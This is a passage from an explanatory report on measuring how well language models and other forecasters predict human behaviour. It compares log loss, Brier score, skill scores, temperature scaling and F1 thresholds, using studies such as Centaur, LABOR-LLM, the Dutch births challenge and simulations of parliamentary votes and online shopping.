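The strongest argument for log loss is that it is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in small probabilities, which can matter to an insurer or a hospital planner. Suppose 1% of a group acts and a forecaster says 0.1%. Compared with the correct forecast, the error raises the log loss by 25% (from 0.056 to 0.070). It raises the Brier score by less than 1%, because the squared difference between 0.001 and 0.01 is tiny.

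Log loss can also be read as a measure of evidence. C's total log-likelihood is 105 nats higher than A's, so the observed outcomes were e¹⁰⁵ times as probable under C's forecasts as under A's. Log-probabilities also add along a sequence, which matters later for scoring texts of many tokens.

Unlike log-likelihood, the Brier score limits each person's contribution to 1, so one absurd forecast, or one voter wrongly recorded as a non-voter, can't decide the result. It also needs no clipping, which is a considerable advantage for stated probabilities because they tend to be round numbers, including some zeros.

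The choice between the two scores often makes little difference. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, found them highly correlated across a wide range of image classifiers. However, those probabilities were read directly from neural networks classifying pictures with one right label, not typed out as figures such as "0%". For behaviour forecasts, it seems safest to report both scores. When they disagree, as they do about A and B, it is usually because one forecaster is making extreme claims and some of them are badly wrong.

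### Skill relative to the base rate

A raw log loss means little by itself. If 2% of people move house in a quarter, giving everyone 0.02 gets a log loss of 0.098, and if half of them vote, giving everyone 0.5 gets 0.693. The first forecaster isn't seven times better than the second. The first behaviour is just rarer. A *skill score* removes most of this effect:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score) / (score of the base rate).

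Skill is 100% for perfect forecasts, 0% for forecasts that score the same as the base rate, and negative for worse ones. On log loss, C has a skill of 25%, B has −33%, and the coin flip has −64%. On the Brier score, C has 28% and B has 8%.

The base rate should come from people other than those tested, since a real forecaster couldn't have known the tested group's rate. This usually raises the log loss only slightly. If A had used last year's rate of 20% instead of 15%, its log loss would have risen from 0.423 to 0.431.

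A skill score can compare a model with a coin flip or market prices instead of the base rate. In Yang and colleagues' results, GPT-5 had the best Brier score of the five highlighted models, at 0.184. This was 26% better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%, and less than 2% better than the market's score, a difference well within the margin of error. They found that the market's score improved as the event approached, so a model tested three hours ahead would look better than the same model tested a week ahead. A skill score for behaviour therefore needs a baseline with the same lead time as the model's forecast.

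### Comparing models after temperature scaling

B's poor log loss could mean that its forecasts contain little information about people's behaviour, or that they contain a good deal but are poorly calibrated. One way to find out is to correct the probabilities as far as a simple adjustment can, then compare log losses again. *Temperature scaling* divides every forecast's log-odds by a single number T, the temperature, which the analyst chooses to minimize log loss on cases with known outcomes. A T above 1 pulls forecasts towards 0.5.

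The best T for B is about 2.3, which changes its forecasts of 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.88 and 0.12 and lowers its log loss from 0.561 to 0.367. A and C are already calibrated, so their best T is 1 and their losses don't change. From best to worst, the order is now C, B, A, which matches how informative each forecaster is about people. B still has a higher loss than C because no single T can change 0.99 to 0.60 and 0.01 to 0.07.

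Ashukha and colleagues call the result the *calibrated log-likelihood*, and they think log-likelihoods should be compared only this way, since otherwise the ranking can be close to arbitrary. In their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, averaging a group of networks' predictions over altered copies of each picture worsened the log-likelihood before scaling but improved it after scaling. To avoid fitting and testing on the same cases, they split the test set randomly in half, fit T on each half, score the other half, and repeat the process five times.

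Their rule is too strict for someone who has to use a model's probabilities without rescaling them. A campaign with no voting records to fit T on will get B's raw 0.561, not the scaled 0.367, so it needs the raw figure. A researcher can compare how much usable information each model's probabilities hold with the scaled figure.

Temperature scaling also has limits. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that a fitted temperature is highly specific to its dataset. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes models that put nearly all their probability on one answer token. The remaining differences between tokens are mostly noise, and no temperature can recover information from them. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the method to stated probabilities by estimating log-odds from them. But a stated 0 or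 1 has infinite log-odds, so it must be clipped first, and the result again depends on the clip value.

### The likelihood of an outcome and the likelihood of a text

So far, "likelihood" has meant the probability a forecaster gave to the observed outcome, whether the person acted or not. Much of the research on language models and human behaviour uses the word for the probability a model assigns to the text of a person's answer. The researcher writes out what the person saw and did, stops just before their next answer, and reads off the model's probability for the words of that answer. If the answer has several tokens, its log-likelihood is the sum of each token's log-probability given the text before it.

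The two agree if the answer is a single token, there are only two possible answers, and the model gives no probability to anything else. Otherwise they can be far apart. Say a woman's recorded answer is "Yes", and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "Yes", 0.2 to "yes" in lower case, 0.2 to "No" and 0.1 to everything else. The loss on the text is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, no better than a coin flip. But if the analyst adds the two spellings of yes and leaves out the last 0.1, the probability of a yes is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 and the loss is 0.25. The model's opinion of the woman is the same in both calculations. (It might write a third number if someone asked it for a percentage.)

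So a model can lower its text loss by learning how the researchers write down answers, without learning anything about people.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known model judged by text likelihood. The researchers built it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B using Psych-101, a dataset they assembled from 160 psychological experiments written out by hand as text. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between slot machines ("bandits") with unknown payoffs. Each text contains one participant's entire session, trial by trial. The researchers added a small set of parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original model's, and trained them to predict the participants' responses. Other tokens, such as the instructions, didn't count towards the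 training loss.

To test the model, they held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. For these people, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood per response was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a set of established cognitive models, each built for a particular kind of task. Converted as before, the typical probability given to the choice a person made was 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur scored better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared.

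Centaur also did better on some experiments outside its training data. When a familiar task came with a new story about magic carpets, the negative log-likelihood per choice was 0.51 for Centaur, 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for the cognitive model. On a task with three bandits, where the training data had versions with two or with more than three, the figures were 0.42, 0.62 and 0.98. Giving the three options equal probability scores ln 3 = 1.10, so the cognitive model's parameters, carried over from a two-bandit task, barely improved on guessing.

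These differences are large, and with nearly a million held-out responses, chance doesn't explain them. It is less clear what they mean, partly because Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with a single set of parameters for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each participant and test them on that participant's other trials. Using one shared set is fair if the aim is to predict the behaviour of new people, but less fair for judging the theories behind the models.

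Some of the 0.14 gap between Centaur and Llama may reflect Centaur having learned the answer format. Namazova and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the original method, computing the language models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary and the cognitive models' over the permitted answers only. Without fine-tuning, Llama can lose probability to tokens that no participant could have chosen. Fitting a temperature for Llama might close a little more of the gap.

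A model can predict a person's choices well without being able to reproduce their behaviour. When Centaur predicts someone's 60th choice, its input includes the previous 59. Namazova and colleagues show how much this history can help, using a model that just repeats the last choice with a fixed probability. If a person switches on 10 of 100 trials, giving 0.9 to a repeat has an average log loss of 0.325, less than half the 0.693 of a coin flip. But the model doesn't take rewards into account, so when it generates its own choices, it will stick with a slot machine that has stopped paying.

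In one test of Centaur, one bandit pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the choices in the data better than Llama did. But when each model played from the start, with its own choices fed back to it, Llama behaved more like the data. Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched at all. The data came from a simulated learner, not from people, which weakens the result as evidence about human behaviour. Still, it shows that a model can assign a higher likelihood to recorded choices and yet reproduce the behaviour less well when it plays freely.

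Their second task had human data. People explore more when they know they have six choices left than when they have one, and Centaur, playing freely, didn't reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had used the same task to argue the reverse, because in their simulations Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and showed a similar amount of exploration aimed at uncertain options. Both results can be right because the two groups measured different things, and a model may match people's average reward but miss the pattern the experiment was designed to reveal. The third task, which was not in the training data, was to sort cards by a hidden rule that changes. A specialized model beat Centaur on it at both prediction and free play.

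**Shortcuts.** The held-out participants did the same experiments as the people in the training data, so any regularity in an experiment's text that gives answers away will appear in both sets and inflate the held-out score. Ding, a co-author of *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, made this point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, comparing Centaur to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing answers. Ding and Wei Liu changed the questions to include the instruction "Please choose option A", which a model that understands the task should obey. Live Science presents the findings as a sign that Centaur was good at memorizing patterns. The experiments with new stories and new structures are evidence against simple memorization, since they weren't in the training data. But Centaur could still have learned habits common to many experiments,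 such as repeating a choice that was rewarded.

The broadest objection is that no likelihood, however good, could show that Centaur models cognition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call it a model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that a real theory of memory forbids some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, whereas Centaur could learn to reproduce that result as readily as the true one. Binz and colleagues do report one thing that Centaur fails to fit. In a game where people had to predict an opponent, Centaur predicted human opponents correctly 64% of the time and artificial ones with matched statistics 35% of the time, much as the human players had. But this result concerns Centaur after it was trained on people, while Orr and colleagues' objection concerns what the same training procedure could have fitted.

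Other critics, including Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, looked for behaviour no person would show. They found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the structure of one of Centaur's showcase tasks, without training them on human choices. Some came close to Centaur's fit. If quite different systems can reach similar scores, we can't use the score to tell which of them works like a mind.

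Forecasters don't need to settle the argument about cognition. Namazova and colleagues themselves say that a simulator needn't explain anything to be useful. Centaur's 0.44 is good evidence that it can predict a new participant's next choice in a familiar kind of experiment, given that participant's earlier choices. But someone who wants to know whether a woman will move house doesn't have 59 earlier choices to give the model, and its likelihood on Psych-101 is little evidence of how well it would do without them.

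### Job histories

Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024), in *LABOR-LLM*, use text likelihood to predict a worker's next occupation from US panel surveys. They turn each person's history into a text resembling a résumé and fine-tune Llama-2 on these texts. There are 335 possible occupations, including unemployment, education and being out of the labour force. The probability of each occupation is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its title, which has 8.3 tokens on average.

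*Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the log loss, so lower is better. Spreading probability evenly over the 335 occupations gives a perplexity of 335. In the largest survey, the smaller Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) did worse than that before any further training, scoring 362. A simple table of how often people in each job had moved to each other job scored 14.6. After training on the surveys, the same Llama-2 scored 8.36, compared with 8.62 for CAREER, a model built for job histories and first trained on 23.7 million résumés.

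Most of Llama-2's loss came from lacking information about which job titles the surveys use and how often. Its perplexity of 362, though worse than random guessing, therefore doesn't show that it had no useful information about careers. Athey and colleagues give two reasons for the 362: the model had not adapted to careers in these surveys, and it gave probability to job titles that aren't on the list. The second reason alone explains little. Across the Llama models and prompts they tried, the generated text began with a valid title at least 68% of the time, and leaving out an invalid 32% would lower 362 only to about 246. Adding the list of titles and ten example résumés to the prompt had a much larger effect. On a tenth of the test data, it cut the perplexity of a long-prompt version of Llama-2 from 241 to 21, with no change to the model.

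About half of the records show a person staying in the same job, which is much easier to predict than where a mover will go. When only moves were counted, the trained model had a perplexity of 23.3, compared with 24.5 for CAREER and 60.0 for the table.

Athey and colleagues also used the text probabilities to forecast whether a person changes occupation, so the same model could be scored with the tests for yes/no outcomes. Its AUC was 0.781, against 0.776 for CAREER and 0.639 for the table, and its probabilities of a change were better calibrated than CAREER's. The calibration surprised them because CAREER has a separate step for predicting changes, while their own training did not treat changes differently.

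However, the good likelihood depended on training and testing on the same population. When the text also included year of birth, the model trained on the largest survey scored 8.18 on that survey, while a model trained on a survey of people born in the early 1980s scored 12.6 on the same test. The difference, about 0.43 nats per record, is more than ten times the gap between the trained Llama-2 and CAREER.

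## F1 when the behaviour is rare

Many models answer questions about behaviour with a plain yes or no, which log loss can't score. Accuracy can, but when few people act, a forecaster can score well by always answering no, which is how A reaches 85%. Researchers who study rare behaviour therefore often report F1, which gives no credit for correct "no" answers.

### Precision, recall and F1

*Precision* is the share of yes forecasts that come true. *Recall* is the share of the people who act to whom the forecaster said yes. If TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

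precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. Suppose a forecaster predicts yes for one of the 1,000 people in the running example, and that person acts. Precision is 1 and recall is 1/150. Their ordinary average is 0.50, but their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.013.

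With a threshold of 0.5, B and C both predict yes for the same 150 people, of whom 90 act, and both predict no for 60 others who act. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 0.60 for both. B's log loss is 0.561 and C's is 0.318, but their F1 scores are the same because F1, like accuracy, depends only on which side of the threshold each forecast falls.

A gives everyone a probability of 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, it predicts yes for nobody, so it has no true positives and its F1 is 0. With a threshold of 0.1, it predicts yes for everybody, which gives a precision of 0.15, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.26, even though its forecasts are the same.

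F1 also depends on which outcome counts as yes. If the question were "Will this person refrain?", A would predict yes for everyone at a threshold of 0.5 and have an F1 of 0.92. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) consider this asymmetry a problem when both kinds of error are costly, as in telling malignant tumours from benign ones.

### Positive-class, macro, weighted and micro F1

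The F1 described so far is the *positive-class* F1. Researchers can also compute an F1 for the noes, by treating no as the outcome to detect, and combine the two. *Macro F1* is their plain average. *Weighted F1* averages them with each class weighted by its share of people. *Micro F1* adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of both classes before applying the formula. When each person gets exactly one answer, every mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so micro F1 equals accuracy.

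| Forecaster | Threshold | F1 for yes | F1 for no | Macro | Weighted | Micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.459 | 0.781 | 0.850 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.261 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.039 | 0.150 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.929 | 0.765 | 0.880 | 0.880 |

So an "F1 of 0.78" could be the weighted score of a forecaster who says no to everyone. Macro F1, which the benchmark HouseholdBench uses, gives the same forecaster 0.46. For a rare behaviour, the positive-class score is the most informative of the four because correct "no" forecasts can't raise it.

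Some studies cover several behaviours and report the average of their F1 scores, also under the name macro F1. Lipton and colleagues show that this average favours rare behaviours. If one behaviour has a base rate of 50% and another has 10%, forecasting yes for everyone scores 0.67 on the first and 0.18 on the second, an average of 0.42. Perfect forecasts of the rare behaviour alone would raise the average to about 0.83, compared with 0.59 for the common one.

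### The best threshold is half the best F1

Lipton and colleagues proved that if the probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. For a large population the argument is short. The denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of yes forecasts plus the number of people who act. Suppose a forecaster has said yes to some people and has reached an F1 of F. Saying yes to one more person, who will act with probability r, adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2r to the numerator. That raises F1 if 2r is greater than F, or

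r > F/2.

The forecaster should label cases "yes" in order from the highest probability down, and stop when the next probability is below half the F1 reached so far. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5.

C reaches an F1 of 0.60 by predicting yes for the 150 people with a probability of 0.60. Everyone else has a probability of 0.0706, which is below half that F1 (0.30), so C shouldn't predict yes for anyone else.

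An uninformative forecaster such as A gives all n people the base rate b. If it says yes to k of them, its expected F1 is

2bk / (bn + k),

which keeps growing as k grows. It therefore does best by saying yes to everyone, at any base rate, and then

F1 = 2b / (1 + b).

Predicting yes for everyone gives an F1 of 0.04 at a base rate of 2%, 0.26 at 15% and 0.67 at 50%. A reported F1 means little until we compare it with this baseline, which requires no knowledge of individuals.

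The usual threshold of 0.5 can make an informative forecaster look useless. Suppose forecaster D gives a probability of 0.40 to 200 people, of whom 80 act, and 0.0875 to the other 800, of whom 70 act. D is calibrated, and its log loss of 0.372 is 12% lower than the base rate's. At a threshold of 0.5, D predicts yes for nobody and its F1 is 0, the same as A's. At a threshold of 0.23, it predicts yes for the 200 and its F1 is 0.46.

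But raising D's F1 lowers its accuracy from 85% to 81%. D now forecasts yes for 200 people, and 120 of those forecasts are wrong. Its probabilities add up to only 150 expected actors, so counting the yes forecasts to estimate how many people will act would give a number a third too high. With A, which forecasts yes for everyone when tuned for F1, the estimate would be more than six times too high.

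When the threshold is tuned to maximize F1, whether a person gets a yes also depends on who else is in the test. A person with a probability of 0.25 gets a yes among D's people, where the best threshold is 0.23, but a no among C's, where it is 0.30. Lipton and colleagues saw an extreme case when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles and chose thresholds to maximize the average F1 over all terms. Their model had learned almost nothing about some rare terms, so the best policy by that measure was to predict yes for nearly every article. The model assigned "Platypus" to more than a third of the test articles. The same problem could occur with a model that forecasts a long list of rare life events.

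In practice, analysts find the threshold by trying many values on cases with known outcomes, and with few cases they can easily pick a bad one. Lipton and colleagues analysed a forecaster whose scores are random. Its best policy is to predict yes for everyone, but if the person with the highest score happens to act, predicting yes for that person alone can give a higher F1 on those cases. This can happen when there are fewer than roughly (1 − b)/b² cases, where b is the base rate, which is about 2,500 cases at a base rate of 2%. Analysts should therefore choose the threshold using different people from those they test on.

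### Choosing a threshold by costs

Someone who has to act on the forecasts can choose a threshold without F1. Let f be the cost of a false positive and m the cost of a miss (a false negative). For a person with probability r, a yes costs (1 − r)f on average and a no costs rm, so yes is the cheaper answer when

r > f / (f + m).

Suppose a shop wastes €1 on each leaflet it sends to someone who won't buy, and loses €19 for each buyer it doesn't send one to. It should then send leaflets to people whose probability of buying is above 0.05. With C's forecasts, the shop sends leaflets to all 1,000 people, because C's lowest forecast is 0.0706, and it wastes €850. With B's forecasts, it sends only 150, because B gives everyone else 0.01. It wastes €60 on leaflets and misses 60 buyers at €19 each, so it loses €1,200 in total. B and C have the same F1 at a threshold of 0.5, but the shop would be €350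 worse off with B, because a threshold based on costs works only if the probabilities are right.

Lipton and colleagues point out that the cost threshold depends only on the costs of the two errors, whereas the F1 threshold also depends on how well the forecaster does on everyone else. Setting F/2 equal to f/(f + m) shows what costs an F1 maximizer implicitly assumes:

m / f = 2/F − 1.

Maximising F1 treats a miss as 2.3 times as bad as a false positive for C, whose F1 is 0.60, and 6.7 times as bad for A, whose F1 is 0.26. So the less a forecaster knows, the more false positives maximising F1 means accepting for each person caught. In a shop or a hospital, the relative harm of the two errors probably doesn't depend on how much the forecaster knows. When that ratio is known, even roughly, it is a better guide to how many false positives to accept.

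### F1 at a fixed base rate

The same forecaster can get very different F1 scores in two populations that differ only in how many people act. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, proposed adjusting such scores to a common base rate. (Their "calibration" refers to the metric and has nothing to do with whether the probabilities are right.) Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the formula for F1. If π is the base rate in the test and π₀ the reference rate, then

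F1 at π₀ = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)).

The weight w makes each false positive count for more if people who don't act would be more common at the reference rate. B and C have 90 true positives, 60 false positives and 60 false negatives at a base rate of 15%.

| Reference base rate | Weight on false positives | F1 of B and C | F1 of always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
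| 15% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 2% | 8.65 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Jørgensen and Hansen used the formula to match patterns of activity inside a language model to tags on online forum posts. Some tags are much more common than others, so ordinary F1 scores aren't comparable across tags.

The adjustment assumes that recall and the share of non-actors wrongly predicted to act would stay the same at the new base rate. This is reasonable if a survey simply over-represents people who act, but less so if the two populations differ in other ways, such as age. The choice of π₀ can also change which forecaster has the higher F1. A forecaster that identifies 135 of the 150 actors but makes 255 false positives has a lower F1 than C at a base rate of 15% (0.50 against 0.60) but a higher one at 50% (0.82 against 0.72).

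### The Dutch births challenge

In the PreFer ("Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands") competition, participants used data up to the end of 2020 to forecast whether Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have at least one new child, biological or adopted, between 2021 and 2023. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues published the results in *Births are difficult to predict* (September 2026).

The first phase used the LISS panel, a long-running survey that covers health, income, values, relationships and plans for children. Outcomes were known for only 1,382 people. The organizers gave participants the outcomes for 987 of them and kept the other 395 for the test, with members of the same household always in the same set. A total of 147 researchers in 41 teams made 69 valid submissions. In the second phase, 12 teams worked with government registers covering about 5.9 million residents. They trained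 their models on data from roughly 4 million people, and the organizers tested 11 valid submissions on more than a million others.

About 15% of people in the registers had a child in those three years, compared with 22% of the survey's test group. The difference comes mostly from missing answers. Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) explain in *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* that if someone reported a birth in 2021 and then left the panel, the outcome is known to be yes. If someone left without reporting a birth, the outcome is unknown, so the organizers had to leave that person out.

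The winning models in both phases were gradient-boosted decision trees, an established method that adds up many small decision trees. The best F1 was 0.59 on the registers and 0.76 on the survey (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.83). The register model found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of its yes forecasts were right. The survey model found a similar share, 66%, but 91% of its yes forecasts were right.

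The supplement also gives log losses and the scores of some simple baselines. One is a logistic regression on age, gender, education, partnership status and existing children. Another, for the survey only, uses a single variable that records whether and when people said they hoped to have a child. We calculated the rows for a constant forecast, which show the log loss from giving everyone the base rate and the F1 from predicting yes for everyone.

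| Data | Forecaster | F1 | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | Constant forecast | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Registers | Demographic baseline | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Registers | Best model | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Survey | Constant forecast | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Survey | Demographic baseline | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Survey | Stated intentions | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Survey | Best model | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

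Both demographic baselines have a lower F1 than predicting yes for everyone. The register baseline scores low because of the threshold. Its AUC is 0.79 and its log loss is about 20% lower than the base rate's, so it clearly distinguishes between people. But the organizers turned its probabilities into yes/no answers at a threshold of 0.5, and few people have an age, family and education that make a birth within three years more likely than not. As a result, the baseline identified only 12% of the people who had a child. The survey baseline's probabilities are themselves poor, since their log loss is worse than that of a constant forecast.

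Sivak and colleagues note that the best models' F1 is three times that of the demographic baselines. This comparison overstates the best models' advantage, at least on the registers, because the winning team tuned its threshold to maximize F1 while the baseline kept 0.5. Just lowering the register baseline's threshold to 0 would raise its F1 from 0.19 to 0.26, and a threshold near half its best F1 would probably raise it much further. One survey team that tuned its threshold chose 0.28.

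Only 38% of the survey models beat the F1 of 0.64 obtained from people's stated intentions. When Sivak and colleagues removed all questions about intentions and retrained the best survey model, which used 86 hand-picked variables, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Another team's model, which used all the variables available from 2017 to 2020, fell from 0.71 to 0.54, so even a much wider set of answers couldn't make up for the missing questions.

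One team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, on "books of life", which describe each person's history in ordinary prose. It scored an F1 of 0.57 on the registers, just behind the winner. But each book also included a phrase giving a gradient-boosted tree model's probability of a birth. The team attributes the score mainly to that phrase, and a version without it did worse in their own tests. When the books instead included the winning model's probabilities, the F1 was 0.50, well below the 0.59 those probabilities scored alone. Limited computing time also kept the books to about three pages each. The 0.57 is therefore poor evidence that a language model can or cannot forecast births well from a life history.

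The survey model's F1 of 0.76 is much higher than the register model's 0.59, but F1 tends to rise with the base rate, which is higher in the survey. Log loss also tends to rise with the base rate, up to a base rate of 50%, which makes the survey model look worse, and the register model's log loss is slightly better. Compared with always forecasting the base rate, the survey model has a skill of about 45% and the register model about 36%.

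Sivak and colleagues tried to make the two comparable. They used the registers to fill in missing outcomes for people in the survey's training set, which lowered its base rate to 15%, and retrained the best survey model. Its F1 on the original test group fell to 0.68. They then randomly removed test-group members who had a child until that group's base rate was also 15%, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average F1 was 0.63, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.69.

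Most of this fall, from 0.76 to 0.68, came from training on different data, since the people in the test were the same. The further drop to 0.63 came from changing the base rate of the test. The arithmetic of F1 alone would have lowered the original model's score very little. With the fixed-base-rate formula, its 0.76 at a base rate of 22% becomes about 0.75 at 15% (our calculation), because the model made so few false positives that giving them more weight hardly matters.

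The interval around 0.63 includes the registers' 0.59, so F1 doesn't show which source is better. Comparing the models on the same people is more informative. In the survey's test group, the register model had a mean squared error of 0.12 and the retrained survey model 0.09, and the interval for the difference (0.01 to 0.05) excludes zero. Part of the survey model's advantage may come from training on the same panel that supplied the test group.

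Even a forecaster who knew everyone's plans would make mistakes, because conception and pregnancy involve chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depend only on age, partnership, intentions and chance. Simulated people who have a partner and want a child try to conceive every month. Their fertility varies at random, and some pregnancies end in loss. A few births result from contraceptive failure among couples who didn't want a child. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the simulated births, using age, partnership and intentions as predictors, and computed its F1 to estimate the ceiling for forecasts.

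The F1 ceiling depends mostly on the share of births that result from contraceptive failure. If that share is 1%, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it is 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned for any reason, the ceilings are 0.86 and 0.88. Nobody can foresee these births in the simulation, so raising their share from 1% to 17% lowers recall at the survey ceiling from 98% to 83% but leaves precision at 91%.

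The best survey model already has that precision, so it falls short only in recall. It misses a third of the people who have a child, while the simulated forecaster misses between 2% and 17%. Better data or methods might close some of this gap, but probably not all. Unlike real people, the simulated people never change their minds, lose a partner or put off trying. Sivak and colleagues regard their ceiling as conservative for such reasons, so the true limit may be lower. It could also be higher, because health or genetic data might predict some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as luck.

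Timing seems to cause many of the misses. The register model's recall was highest for births in early 2021 and fell over the three years, most steeply in the first months. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

### Votes and purchases

In a parliament, the rare outcomes are votes against and abstentions. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) used four language models to simulate 710 members of the European Parliament in 47 votes from 2024. The models received a description of the politician and anonymized speeches from the debate, then answered "for", "against" or "abstain". Of the 27,770 real votes, about 77% were for, 17% against and 6% abstentions.

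The study's best weighted F1 is 0.793, from Llama 3.1 70B. Always answering "for" gets 0.666, because its F1 is about 0.87 for votes in favour, which carry 77% of the weight, and 0 for the other two classes. The macro F1 of this constant answer would be only 0.29. Llama 3.1 70B beats the constant answer on weighted F1, but it closes only 38% of the gap between 0.666 and a perfect score, and it almost never predicted an abstention.

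Weighted F1 can fall when a model gets better at predicting the rare outcomes. The smallest Qwen model, given a summary of each politician's Wikipedia article, answered "for" 95% of the time and had a weighted F1 of 0.712. When Kreutner and colleagues had it reason in writing first, it answered "for" 84% of the time. Its F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.28 on votes against and from 0.02 to 0.11 on abstentions, but its weighted F1 fell to 0.697. By our calculation, its macro F1 rose from about 0.37 to 0.41.

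Two studies of online shopping report F1 scores of 0.34 and 0.9 for predicting whether a customer buys, and the lower score is the better evidence of forecasting ability. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 real Amazon sessions. A model was given all of a customer's actions before the last one and had to generate that last action, which in reality was either a purchase or closing the window. Customers bought something in 4,432 sessions, a base rate of 14%. Always predicting a purchase would therefore give an F1 of 0.24, compared with the reported 0.34.

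The two best fine-tuned models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, both scored 0.34, modestly better than 0.24. None of the models that Lu and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning reached 0.24. The best of them, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.20, and the Claude models of 2024 and early 2025 scored between 0.13 and 0.19. Comparing these scores with 0.24 assumes that the test sessions had the same base rate as the whole dataset. The prompted models tended to predict a purchase when the real customer had left. They could also predict more shopping, which was always wrong at the last step, so their scores may be low partly because they failed to recognize that the session was over.

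On a second dataset, with 692 sessions from 51 people, a fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.76 and the best prompted model 0.51. We can't conclude that these shoppers were more than twice as predictable without knowing how many sessions ended in a purchase. If half did, always predicting a purchase would score 0.67.

The F1 of 0.9 comes from Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*. They asked 40 people to shop on Amazon with its chatbot, Rufus, for items such as a monitor or a wedding outfit. They then gave a language model each person's profile and had it act as that person's "digital twin" on the same tasks. Sun and colleagues cite the F1 as evidence that the twins matched people's decisions about whether to buy.

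All the participants bought something, as the tasks invited them to. The base rate was therefore 100%, and a program that always buys would have scored an F1 of 1. The twins added a product to the cart in 76 of 80 sessions and were wrong not to in the other four. Because everyone in the study bought something, no score could show whether the twins can tell buyers from non-buyers. The choice of product was a harder test, and the twins picked the same one as their human counterparts in only 1.3% of cases.

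## Token probabilities, stated numbers and repeated answers compared

Token probabilities, stated probabilities and sampled frequencies often give different forecasts for the same person, and the choice between them can change which of two models looks better.

### Token probabilities

At each step a language model computes a score (a *logit*) for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the prompt stops where the answer should begin, the tester can look up the probabilities of Yes and No. Other tokens get some probability too, so the tester rescales the two:

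P(yes) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

With 0.45 on Yes, 0.15 on No and 0.40 on everything else, the forecast is 0.75. It would also be 0.75 with 0.0003 on Yes and 0.0001 on No, when the model was about to write something else entirely. A study should therefore report the total probability on the permitted answers. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, checked this total for base models and found it as high as 0.98 even in a model with half a billion parameters. (A *base model* has only learned to predict text. An *instruction-tuned* model has had further training to follow requests, as nearly all chatbots have.)

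If the answers are longer than one token, the tester can compare whole answers instead. *Necessary for What?* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, scores each complete permitted answer and normalizes the scores over all of them.

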